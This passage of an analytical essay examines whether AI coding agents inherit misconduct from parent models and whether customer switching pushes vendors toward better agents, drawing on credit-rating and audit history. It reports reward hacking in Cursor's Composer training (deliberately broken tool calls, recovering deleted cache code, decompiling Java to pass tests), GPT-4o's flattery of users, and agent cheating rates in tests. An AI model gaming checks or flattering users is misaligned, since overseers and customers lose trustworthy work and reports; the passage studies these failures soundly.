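All these datasets were bad on purpose. The evidence on harmless data is mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein saw some decline even after training on secure code, but the harmless control datasets in the newer study had almost no effect. Unnoticed faults in a firm's own records are probably a greater risk. If its bookkeepers have skipped the same check for years, an agent trained on their work would learn to skip it too, and perhaps to cut corners elsewhere.

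Even when fine-tuning changes a model broadly, its behavior can still reflect the parent model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the parent's internal activity on a question to partly predict how misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer to that question would be.

### Training a character on purpose

Good examples might improve an agent's character, just as bad ones can spoil it. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small models 11 characters, including loving, sarcastic and malicious ones. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each character. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered in character, and the small model learned to prefer those answers to its own. The small model then wrote 12,000 reflections and conversations in character and was trained on those too.

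To test how well the models kept the character, the researchers told them to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. Models that had been given the character only through instructions often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant, while the trained models mostly stayed in character.

A second test began each conversation with an answer from the original model, then asked the trained model to say more. A separate program was used to identify the character from the reply. Its accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. For models trained without the 12,000 reflections and conversations, it was between 0.66 and 0.84.

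The training worked well for manner, but a firm that dismisses an agent for cheating cares more about conduct. When the researchers asked differently trained versions of Llama where to buy steroids, all of them declined, whether sarcastically, gently or poetically. The tests also didn't give the models tools, long tasks or a reason to cheat.

Character training can also reduce variety. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training in the loving character. If many firms train towards the same ideal with the same teacher, their agents may resemble one another more than the parent models did. That would be welcome if the ideal is honest work and the training achieves it, but any fault in the shared training method would appear in every firm's agent.

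### Cursor and its Composer models

Cursor has gone much further with in-house training than most firms could. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) explains that the company depended on models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with both. It chose Kimi K2.5 as the base model for Composer 2 after comparing candidates on coding knowledge, related skills and how efficiently they ran, and it does not list conduct among its criteria.

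Cursor continued Kimi's pretraining on a large body of code, then used reinforcement learning in close copies of real working sessions. It rewarded correct code, good style and clear communication, and penalised faults such as leaving items on a to-do list unfinished. The resulting model, Composer 2, scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 36.0 for Kimi. On the public test SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi scored 65.1 when Cursor ran that test, but Kimi's developer reported 73.0, so the size of the improvement is less certain.

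Cursor didn't mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the connection after users spotted it. Moonshot called the arrangement an authorised commercial partnership in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing used to train the final model went into its parent, Kimi. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Kimi's training did. But computing is a poor measure of how much of the parent's character remains. The Llama model in Bhatia's study took on a new stance within a tenth of one short training stage, and a vast amount of coding practice might not change a habit of hiding failures.

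A firm can teach its agent to cheat while trying to improve it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes training the company's agent, Composer, on the reactions of real users. The team at first discarded any example in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make a broken tool call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task and avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write.

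The team fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures and the second by changing the reward. It argues that cheating is harder to get away with when real users judge the work, and that each attempt to cheat amounts to a bug report. That holds for failures that users notice, but a user who never opens a file won't complain that the agent damaged it.

Composer 2.5, which has the same parent model, trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one kind, in which the company removed a feature from a program and rewarded the model for rebuilding it so that the tests passed. The model once recovered deleted code from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor caught both tricks with monitoring tools. A firm without such tools might have rewarded them and ended up with a worse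 agent than it started with, because models that learn harmless cheating tend to cheat elsewhere too.

On this evidence, Cursor can claim that Composer 2 is better at coding than Kimi and that it corrected particular bad habits. Cursor has not shown that Composer cheats or deceives less than Kimi. The technical report lists several behavior tests, including one for whether the model leaves code alone when a user only asks a question, but its results section compares the models on coding accuracy and cost.

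Outsiders can't easily get the missing information, because *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data as undisclosed. Some habits could even have come from Claude through Moonshot's model, if Anthropic is right that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers.

Cursor has since moved towards training from scratch. In July 2026, SpaceXAI released the first model it had trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). By December, SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*). A new base model removes the direct inheritance from Kimi, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave better. Grok 4.7 cheated in 51% of runs on Gray Swan's tracker, though we can't tell from that result how Composer would have done or whether Cursor's methods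 contributed to it.

### How to tell whether the agent is different

A firm could settle the question by giving the parent and the new agent the same instructions, tools and jobs, then comparing what they do. The jobs should differ from those used in training, because an agent may have learned to behave well only on those. Domingues and colleagues did this by leaving out test questions about the fine-tuning subject. For most of their datasets, they also trained a second model on the same prompts with harmless answers, which separates the effect of the answers from that of fine-tuning itself.

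The comparison has to account for skill. On Cursor's benchmark, Kimi failed 64% of tasks and Composer 2 failed 39%. If each model cheated on a quarter of the tasks it couldn't do honestly, Kimi would cheat on 16% of all tasks and Composer 2 on about 10%, even though they are equally inclined to cheat. Including tasks that neither model can do honestly would reveal that equal inclination, since both would cheat on a quarter of them.

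A firm also needs to test each model in about 430 separate situations to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in cheating from 10% to 5%. Running ten situations 43 times each would not be enough, because one unusual situation could decide the result.

Recording the situations in which each model cheats shows whether the new agent is different, as well as whether it is better. Suppose the parent and the new agent are tested in the same 1,000 situations and each cheats in 100, so the new agent is no more honest. If they cheat in 80 of the same situations, the new agent has inherited most of the parent's fault. If they share only 10, the overlap expected by chance, the firm has a different agent.

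The situations should look like real work. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says that when the model recognises an environment as fake, it behaves differently and tries tricks to get a better reward.

A firm that has the weights of both models can also compare their internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that differences in a model's internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning reveal the subject of the training, even when the model is processing unrelated text. A buyer could use this method to learn what a vendor had trained on, but not how the agent will behave.

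Any result applies only to the version tested. By training on live users, Cursor could release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, so a comparison might be out of date the same day.

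## Do lost customers lead vendors to train better agents?

Most firms can't afford to train an agent from scratch, so they depend on vendors to correct the models they buy. The threat of replacement may have no effect on the agent, but it may influence the vendor, which needs revenue and decides how the next version will behave. If enough customers left because an agent hid its failures, the vendor would have a reason to train one that reports them.

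### Customers who go round in a circle

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to a worsening product by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. Exit hurts a firm only if the firm loses more customers than it gains. When every competitor's product has the same fault, the unhappy customers of each firm move to the others, and no firm loses on balance. Hirschman thought this could benefit the firms, because customers who are busy looking for a better product complain less, even if no such product exists.

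Suppose four AI vendors have 1,000 customers each, and every year a tenth of each vendor's customers leave because its agent hides failures. If the departing customers spread evenly over the other three vendors, each vendor loses 100 customers and gains 100.

But each vendor also has a reason to repair the shared fault. If only one does, it keeps its own customers and still gains 100 from its rivals in the first year, while each rival loses a net 33. Customers don't need to know beforehand which vendor is better, since those who reach it by chance will stay. A shared fault should therefore last only if customers can't tell when it is gone, or if repairing it is impossible or costs more than the extra customers are worth. Some faults of AI agents may be that hard to repair, because they come from training that rewards whatever a program can check.

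Research on other industries gives Hirschman some support. In *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2021) studied 4 million tweets to or about US airlines. Customers tweeted more when service got worse, and the increase was larger in markets where the airline had a large share of the flights and travellers had fewer alternatives. In *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, Beard, Macher and Mayo also found considerable support for Hirschman in data on local telephone service, although in theory more competition could either raise or lower the number of complaints.

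### What a vendor stands to lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, are more hopeful about the effect of customers leaving. They argue that a firm may deliver good quality even if its managers place no value on honesty and no court enforces its promises, because customers won't return if it cheats them.

Suppose a vendor charges p a year for its agent. A careful agent costs the vendor c a year per customer, and a careless one costs s less. If the vendor secretly supplies the careless agent, it saves s for a year and then loses every customer. At an interest rate of i, honesty pays if

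s ≤ (p − c) / i.

The right-hand side is today's value of all profits from next year onwards. With a price of 100, a cost of 80, a saving of 20 and an interest rate of 5%, the vendor would gain 20 by cheating and lose future profits worth 400. If competition pushes the price down to 80, the vendor has no future profit to lose, so it cheats. Klein and Leffler conclude that when customers can't check quality before they buy, good quality may require a price above the competitive one. They also assume a cheating firm can expand its sales, which raises the price needed to prevent cheating.

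Price competition could therefore make AI agents less trustworthy. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in a month. Vendors' costs are falling too, so the price drop doesn't prove that their margins are shrinking. Klein and Leffler also argue that investments a firm can't recover help to keep it honest, and leading vendors have spent billions on models that would be worth little without customers.

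The formula assumes that every customer leaves. If only some do, the vendor can keep supplying the careless agent to the rest. In the example with a price of 100, honesty is then more profitable only if cheating would cause a net loss of at least 53% of customers. If carelessness saved 2 instead of 20, the threshold would be about 10%. In Hirschman's circle the net loss is zero, so cheating is more profitable at any price.

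A vendor loses the customers who see the fault, can find a vendor without it, and can afford to move. If each condition rules out half of the remaining customers, the vendor loses only an eighth of its customers. It also has to work out why they left, or it may cut its price instead of fixing the fault.

### Can customers see the fault and know whom to blame?

Customers notice when an agent fails a task, but they may not notice that it skipped a check. Even AISI needed a monitor to find cheating in its tests. Published misconduct rankings now give customers some of this information. They also suggest that switching vendors can get a customer a model that cheats less, but won't eliminate the mistakes that nearly all models make.

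Klein and Leffler assume that customers know which firm made the product. They note that if customers can't tell, one firm's poor quality reduces sales for the whole industry, so no firm bears the full loss from its own faults. A customer who disliked a habit that Cursor's model inherited from Moonshot's Kimi might have left Cursor without Moonshot learning why.

They also assume that a cheating firm can't return under a new name. An AI vendor keeps its name but often replaces its models, and customers may treat each new version as a fresh start.

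### How often do firms leave a vendor?

In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at startups and large companies. Over the previous year, 11% had switched vendors, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor, and 23% had done neither. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had adopted Claude Sonnet 4, and the share using Sonnet 3.5 had dropped from 83% to 16%. Firms readily replace an old model with a newer one from the same vendor, and the vendor loses no customer when they do.

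Menlo invests in Anthropic, but independent data from the same year show a similar pattern. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) tracked daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of rival models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta showed no obvious change.

Newer figures come from the payment records of Ramp, a company that handles cards and bills for American businesses, so they don't depend on what managers remember. According to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing about 4% of their business customers a month in January 2026. At that rate, if all customers were equally likely to cancel, 39% would do so within a year. But few seemed to be replacing one vendor with the other, since 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI.

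Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports more movement by spring, with 43% of Anthropic's customers having switched from another vendor. That figure isn't comparable with Menlo's 11%, because it covers only the customers of a fast-growing vendor. Among businesses that paid either OpenAI or Anthropic, 52% paid both, up from about 41% in January.

Large companies also spread their work across several AI models or platforms. a16z, an investor in OpenAI, found that 81% of the 100 companies it surveyed were using or testing at least three families of models, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Okta, which manages employees' logins, found that most of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform in June 2026.

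A firm with a second vendor in place can move work to it easily. Taboga (2026) explains in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that a firm without one may have to rebuild permissions, connections to other software, and prompts and tests tuned to the old model. Having to rebuild these doesn't stop a firm that expects large savings. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. On OpenRouter, where switching is unusually easy, closed models from the four leading American developers fell from 62% of traffic in January 2026 to 23% in July.

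Vendors may have trouble interpreting these movements. A firm that shifts half its work to a rival doesn't show up as a cancellation, and cancellation counts are noisy. A vendor with 10,000 business customers that loses 4% a month expects 400 cancellations, and chance alone typically moves that number by about 20 in either direction. The vendor couldn't tell from the count if a fault had driven away 20 more customers.

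Vendors notice complaints from large customers more easily. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. On average, each of these customers brings in almost 400 times as much revenue as one of the others, so a complaint from one of them may matter more to a vendor than hundreds of smaller customers leaving without complaint.

### Does conduct or performance drive the choice?

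The best evidence that an agent's conduct matters to customers is a Menlo survey quoted by Willison (2024), in which 46% of organisations named security and safety among their reasons for moving to a new model. Slightly fewer named price (44%), performance (42%) or expanded capabilities (41%). But "security and safety" probably includes protecting company data, which has little to do with whether an agent cheats.

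Later evidence suggests that customers choose models on performance and price. In 2025 Menlo Ventures found that builders consistently chose the most capable models over cheaper or faster ones, and in 2026 it again concluded that spending follows capability. Ramp mentions customers turning against OpenAI or Anthropic over policy stances, product updates and billing. A policy stance is a kind of conduct, but it is the company's rather than the agent's.

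Conduct and performance overlap. An agent that reports unfinished work as done is dishonest, but a customer who discovers this may just call it a bad product. Customers who demand better performance are therefore partly demanding good conduct, but only where they can see the result.

Two vendors grew despite problems with their models' conduct. Moonshot acknowledged that Kimi K3 could be too proactive and make unexpected decisions for users when a request was ambiguous. Taboga reports that demand still exceeded Moonshot's capacity soon after launch, and that the company had to pause new subscriptions.

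The other vendor is SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* put its share of businesses at 4% in July 2026, and by October that share had risen to 6.3%. Its Grok 4.7 did badly on Gray Swan's test of cheating, but those results weren't published until December. Customers may not have known about the cheating when they chose SpaceXAI, so their choice doesn't show that they were indifferent to it.

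### How have vendors responded to misconduct?

In April 2025, OpenAI quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that had made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI said that trials with users had gone well, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. It thought that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

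Users complained and posted examples online, and OpenAI began to restore the old version within days. That was too fast for lost subscriptions (exit) or a regulator to have forced the decision. The more likely cause is public complaint (voice), which the press amplified.

Customer pressure can also favour bad conduct. Users' approval had helped produce the flattery. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

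The summer of 2026 offers a harsher test. If business customers punish misconduct, OpenAI should have lost some of them after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The table shows the share of businesses in Ramp's data that paid each company. The June figures come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, the July and August figures from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), and the October figures from Kharazian.

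| Month in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| August | 39.8% | 43.8% |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% |

OpenAI's share kept growing after the attack, though more slowly than Anthropic's, as it had before the attack. Anthropic gained 1.5 points on OpenAI in June and only a quarter of a point in August. Anthropic is an imperfect comparison because its own Mythos 5 attacked real targets in AISI's test, but its share kept rising too.

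These shares could miss firms that cut their AI spending without stopping it. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains that Ramp counts a business as an adopter if it made any payment for AI that month, so a firm that halved its spending would still count. Ramp's sample also leans towards technology companies and leaves out many of the largest firms.

Spending by the heaviest users fell by 9.7% in August, to a median of $7,205 per employee a month. Ramp suggests summer holidays, price cuts and a move to cheaper models as causes. By October the median had risen to $10,200, and businesses were spending 2.1% more on OpenAI's tokens than in September. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a lasting revolt by large customers.

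If few customers left, their departure can't explain why OpenAI's newest models cheat so rarely in Gray Swan's tests. Fear of losing customers might explain it, even if few left. But in Klein and Leffler's theory, a vendor has this fear only if it believes customers would leave after discovering misconduct, and OpenAI had little reason to believe that after the summer. Pressure from regulators, courts and the press, or the developers' own concern, seems a more likely cause. Sales figures can't show which of these mattered most.

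Customers and regulators can also want opposite things from a vendor. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, cites Kharazian's view that Anthropic's Fable 5 had disappointing sales because of its price and regulators' data-retention requirements. Anthropic had angered some users by warning that it had to keep their data for 30 days. Such records could help a vendor find out what an agent did wrong, but they gave many customers a reason to buy from another vendor.

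## What happened with rating agencies and auditors?

Businesses have not been buying AI agents long enough to show how years of free switching affect a fault that all vendors share, but credit rating and auditing have a longer record. In both industries, a few large firms do similar work for similar pay, clients can switch between them, and failures have cost the public heavily.

### Who pays for a credit rating?

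A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The best grade is triple-A, and investors call the weakest grades junk. The company, bank or government that issues a bond usually pays for the rating, while the investors who buy the bond rely on it. Investors want the rating to be accurate, but only the issuer, which wants a high rating, can dismiss the agency.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has officially recognised ten credit rating agencies. In a staff report, the SEC (2025) counted more than 2.1 million outstanding ratings at the end of 2023. S&P had issued 50% of them, Moody's 32% and Fitch 12%. Together the three had 94%, down from 98.8% in 2007, and earned 92% of the industry's revenue. These shares of ratings give about 3,670 on the concentration index used earlier for AI vendors, equivalent to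 2.7 agencies of equal size. Menlo's figures for business spending on AI imply a similar number.

Regulation helped the three agencies reach this position. In 1975 the SEC began using ratings to decide how much capital brokers must hold against the bonds they own. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), SEC staff chose to recognise the three agencies that already dominated. The SEC added only four more by 2000 and never defined how an agency could qualify. Investors' rules also favour the three. According to an opinion piece in Open Banker, CalPERS, the largest American public pension fund, accepts only their ratings in several of its investment programmes.

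Issuers do switch agencies where such rules matter less. For securities that pool many commercial mortgages, DBRS rated 37% of new deals by value in 2022 and none in 2023, while KBRA's share rose from 72% to 100%. The SEC's figures don't show whether the issuers moved for better analysis, a lower fee or a more lenient rating.

### How the mortgage ratings failed

Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans into a security and cut it into slices. The top slice was paid first, so it lost money only if a great many borrowers defaulted, and the rating agencies usually rated it triple-A. Banks then bundled lower slices from many such securities into a new product, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and sliced that too. Much of a CDO could also get a triple-A rating, on the theory that the loans behind it would not all go bad together.

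Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry. When house prices fell across the country, the loans went bad together. The Commission reports in its conclusions that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

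An investor who lost faith in Moody's and switched to S&P would have gained very little. The Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* found that Moody's and S&P had each rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007, and that many of the securities they had rated triple-A had been downgraded to junk by 2010. Both agencies began mass downgrades within days of each other in July 2007. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or issued warnings on over 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs.

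The inquiry blamed several things at Moody's, including faulty computer models, pressure from the banks that paid for ratings, and the pursuit of market share. The models shared a blind spot, much as separately trained AI models share wrong answers. The pressure was financial. According to a hearing statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the annual revenue of the top three agencies rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from complex products of this kind. It is hard to say how much each cause contributed to the failure, and they call for different remedies, because an agency that doesn't understand a risk will miss it no matter who pays for the rating.

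### Does another agency help?

For years, legislators and regulators had wanted more competition for Moody's and S&P. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used Fitch's growth to study the effects of more competition. They measured competition by Fitch's market share in each industry and looked at how the two older agencies' ratings of companies and their bonds changed as that share grew.

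The ratings went up and became less informative. They became less correlated with bond yields, which are higher when investors consider a borrower risky. The ratings also became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. One explanation is that issuers could now switch to a third agency, so the older two became more lenient to keep their business.

However, Fitch did not gain share at random. If it grew fastest in industries where ratings were changing for some other reason, its growth would appear to cause a change that would have happened anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the corporate bond market and found no link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries.

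The evidence from government bonds is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS did. So we can't conclude that a similar competitor always makes ratings worse, but none of this work offers much evidence that a third agency paid in the same way would make them better.

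### Shopping for a favourable rating

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models mathematically how competition between rating agencies could do harm. An issuer sees its rating before deciding whether to pay to have it published. Agencies may inflate a rating to win the fee, at some risk to their reputation, and some investors take published ratings at face value. In this model, two agencies following the same rating policy serve investors worse than a monopoly would, because the issuer can shop between them. The model also predicts that agencies understate risk more in booms than in recessions.

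Shopping for ratings does damage even if every agency is honest. If each agency has a 20% chance of mistakenly rating a weak bond triple-A, and the agencies' mistakes are independent, an issuer that consults two agencies and publishes only the better rating will get a triple-A 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). With three agencies, the chance rises to 49%.

This is the best-of-four calculation from earlier with the chooser's interest reversed, and so likeness between the providers has the opposite effect. If the two agencies' errors have a correlation of r, the chance of at least one triple-A rating is

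0.36 − 0.16 × r.

At r = 0.5 it is 28%, and at r = 1 it is back to 20%, because the second agency always makes the same mistake as the first. Variety helps an issuer looking for a mistaken agency as much as it helps a principal looking for a faithful agent.

Bolton and his co-authors propose that issuers pay before they see the rating and that every rating be made public. Paying first removes the agency's reason to please the issuer, and publishing every rating lets investors see the opinions the issuer would have hidden. In the example, an investor who insisted on triple-A from both independent agencies would be misled about a weak bond only 4% of the time.

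The result depends on the trusting investors. If all investors knew that issuers shopped for ratings, and paid less for any bond with only one published rating, issuers would gain little from shopping. Moody's and S&P have also long rated nearly all large American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer liked the result, so issuers have less room to shop there than in mortgage securities. The model therefore fits the mortgage failure better than it fits the companies Becker and Milbourn studied.

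### An agency that investors pay

Competition from Egan-Jones, a small American agency that began by selling its ratings to investors, seems to have had a better effect. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones started to cover it. Afterwards, S&P's ratings responded more closely to changes in the company's credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. Issuers still paid S&P, but investors could now compare its ratings with another agency's.

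The main objection is that Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when. It may have picked companies that investors had begun to worry about, and S&P might have looked harder at those anyway. Comparing each company with itself over time controls for lasting differences between companies, but not for a change that happens at the same time as the new coverage.

Being paid by investors does not make an agency more accurate, either. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with the three large agencies. They found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Investors who already own a bond do not want it downgraded, and research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) suggests that such preferences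 can bias the ratings investors pay for.

These findings are compatible with Xia's. A second opinion can expose a careless first one even if it is no better on average, as long as it isn't wrong for the same reasons. This gives firms that use AI agents a reason to choose a checker whose maker gains nothing from a flattering report. A checker from another vendor paid in the same way may not be enough.

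The subscriber-paid agencies did not stay different, though. According to the SEC (2026), the successors of two others, LACE and Realpoint, switched to charging issuers because they wanted to compete with the large agencies. Egan-Jones now promotes private ratings, which clients request and usually only they see. In 2022 the SEC found that Egan-Jones had broken a rule against rating for any client that supplies 10% or more of its revenue. (Egan-Jones settled without admitting or denying this.) In March 2026 the SEC refused to exempt Egan-Jones from the same rule for a large insurance client, and in August it rejected the company's application to rate government and asset-backed securities. Egan-Jones plans to apply again.

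Small rating agencies paid by issuers face the same temptations as large ones. SEC examiners found that a senior employee involved in sales at one small agency discussed with an analyst the need to act on numerous ratings, and that a rating committee then met at short notice to do so. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings.

### Why raters copy one another

Comparing agents with each other can hide a fault they share, as the discussion of relative evaluation showed, and it can also create one. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, explains why a manager who is judged against his peers may ignore what he knows and copy them.

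Suppose two analysts must each judge whether a bond is sound or unsound, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Half of all analysts are able, but nobody knows which ones, including the analysts themselves. Able analysts all see the same evidence, which points to the right answer 80% of the time. The others do no better than chance. The first analyst publishes a view, then the second does, and later everyone learns whether the bond was sound.

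If both analysts report honestly, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the second one is able:

| | First analyst was right | First analyst was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second analyst was right | 65% | 53% |
| Second analyst was wrong | 13% | 46% |

An analyst who is wrong alone looks incompetent, but a mistake shared with other analysts may well be due to misleading evidence, which fools all able analysts at once. Scharfstein and Stein call this "sharing the blame."

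Now suppose the second analyst's evidence contradicts the first analyst's published view. Neither is more likely to be right. If she reports what she sees, her reputation will end up at 53% or 13%, an average of 33%. If she copies the first analyst, it will be 65% or 46%, an average of about 56%, so she copies. Once observers expect her to copy, they learn nothing about her from agreement and her reputation stays at 50%, which is still higher than 33%. Investors then see two published opinions but get only the first analyst's information.

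Keynes wrote in 1936 that it is better for reputation "to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". In the example, though, being right alone (53%) is somewhat better than being wrong together (46%), and the copying is driven by the risk of being wrong alone.

The argument depends on able people making the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, an analyst who was wrong would have a 29% chance of being able whatever the first analyst had said, so she would have no reason to copy. Reputation therefore pushes everyone else towards the best performers' blind spots only in fields where those performers share them.

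Herding of this kind could explain why no large agency rated mortgage securities very differently from the others, but their simultaneous failure doesn't prove it, because similar models and fees would have produced much the same ratings without any copying.

With AI, buyers are the most likely to herd. If an agent fails, a manager who chose the best-selling one can point out that every competitor had the same trouble, while a manager who chose an obscure one has to defend the choice alone. Firms may therefore crowd onto one or two vendors even when a less popular one would suit them better, which would spread any fault in the popular models to more firms.

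### Arthur Andersen's clients

In 2002 all of Arthur Andersen's clients had to find new auditors at once. An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of its shareholders, although the company pays the fee. Andersen was one of five firms that audited nearly all large American companies. One of its clients was Enron, an energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts for years. Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice by destroying documents, and a jury convicted it in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen had long since stopped auditing public companies.

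Most of Andersen's clients went to the firms most like it. The US General Accounting Office (2003), in *Public Accounting Firms*, tracked more than a thousand public companies that left Andersen and found that nearly nine in ten hired one of the four remaining large firms. Smaller auditors picked up mainly smaller clients, because few had the staff or international offices to audit a multinational.

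Some Andersen clients kept the same auditors under a new name, because whole Andersen teams joined the surviving firms and took their clients with them. A customer who moves between two AI products with the same base model is in a similar position. Blouin, Grein and Rountree studied about 400 former Andersen clients in *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change* (2007). Companies for which a change would be costly tended to follow their old team, while those whose shareholders had more reason to distrust management tended to choose a new one. The study found little evidence that forcing companies to change auditors improves their accounts.

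*Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Eisenberg and Macey, 2004) found no significant difference between how often Andersen's large clients and those of its rivals had to correct their published accounts. If that is right, the market removed an auditor that was about as reliable as its substitutes, and there may have been little to gain from switching firms.

Even so, the accounts of former Andersen clients became more cautious. Cahan and Zhang (2006), in *After Enron*, looked at abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that isn't explained by cash received or the normal course of business. Large ones can mean that managers are making results look better than they are. In 2002, former Andersen clients had lower abnormal accruals than comparable clients of the other four firms, and their accruals had fallen further. New accounting laws that year can't easily explain the gap, since they applied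 to both groups. Cahan and Zhang think the new auditors saw these clients as a legal risk and insisted on conservative figures. Nagy (2005) also found better reporting after the change of auditor, but only among smaller clients, which have less power to argue with an auditor.

The studies measure audit quality in different ways, and accruals measure it only indirectly, since cautious accounts are not always accurate. Together, the studies suggest that replacing an auditor with a similar one improved quality somewhat, because fear made the new auditors more careful. An AI model that replaces a discredited one will be more careful only if the vendor has retrained it or the customer's instructions make it so.

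The collapse also made it harder to dismiss another auditor, because so few substitutes were left. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four survivors, admitted to helping clients evade taxes through fraudulent shelters. It paid $456 million, and the Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. Another conviction might have left the largest companies with three auditors to choose from, and often fewer in practice, because an auditor can't audit a company if it also does certain kinds of consulting for it.

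### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The rating agencies shared incentives more than they shared character. If Xia is right, S&P improved when a rival with a different source of payment appeared, even though the same parties still paid S&P. Auditors who took over Andersen's clients became stricter as soon as they had more to lose. People can respond to a new incentive within weeks. A trained model changes only if its vendor responds to the incentive, and customers see any effect in a later version.

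The part of the mortgage failure caused by faulty models is a closer match to the problem with AI agents. Analysts at different agencies could all underestimate how many loans would default together without anyone intending it, just as separately trained AI models can all misread the same tax form. Paying the analysts differently would have given them a reason to look for the mistake, but they might still have missed it.

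A bigger difference is what the client wants. A bank selling mortgage securities profited from a rating that was too high, and the loss fell on whoever bought them. Even investors dislike seeing their bonds downgraded, so ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", a phrase quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*. Competition between agencies gave the banks the high ratings they wanted. A firm that runs an AI agent usually bears the loss itself when the agent skips checks. Like Hirschman's customers, who move between equally bad products, it wants a good one, so competition between vendors should push towards better conduct when the firm can see the skipped checks.

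This advantage disappears when the firm uses an agent for work that outsiders rely on. A manufacturer might ask an agent to decide whether a product meets a safety standard, or a lender might ask one to justify its treatment of borrowers. Like an issuer, such a firm may prefer the more lenient model. It can also shop around far more easily than an issuer could, because another opinion takes minutes and nobody needs to know about the first. If each of four independent models would wrongly approve an unsafe product one time in five, at least one would approve it 59% of the time. If the four models always made the same mistake, the figure would stay at 20%. The public is then better protected if the models are alike, as long as they are usually right.

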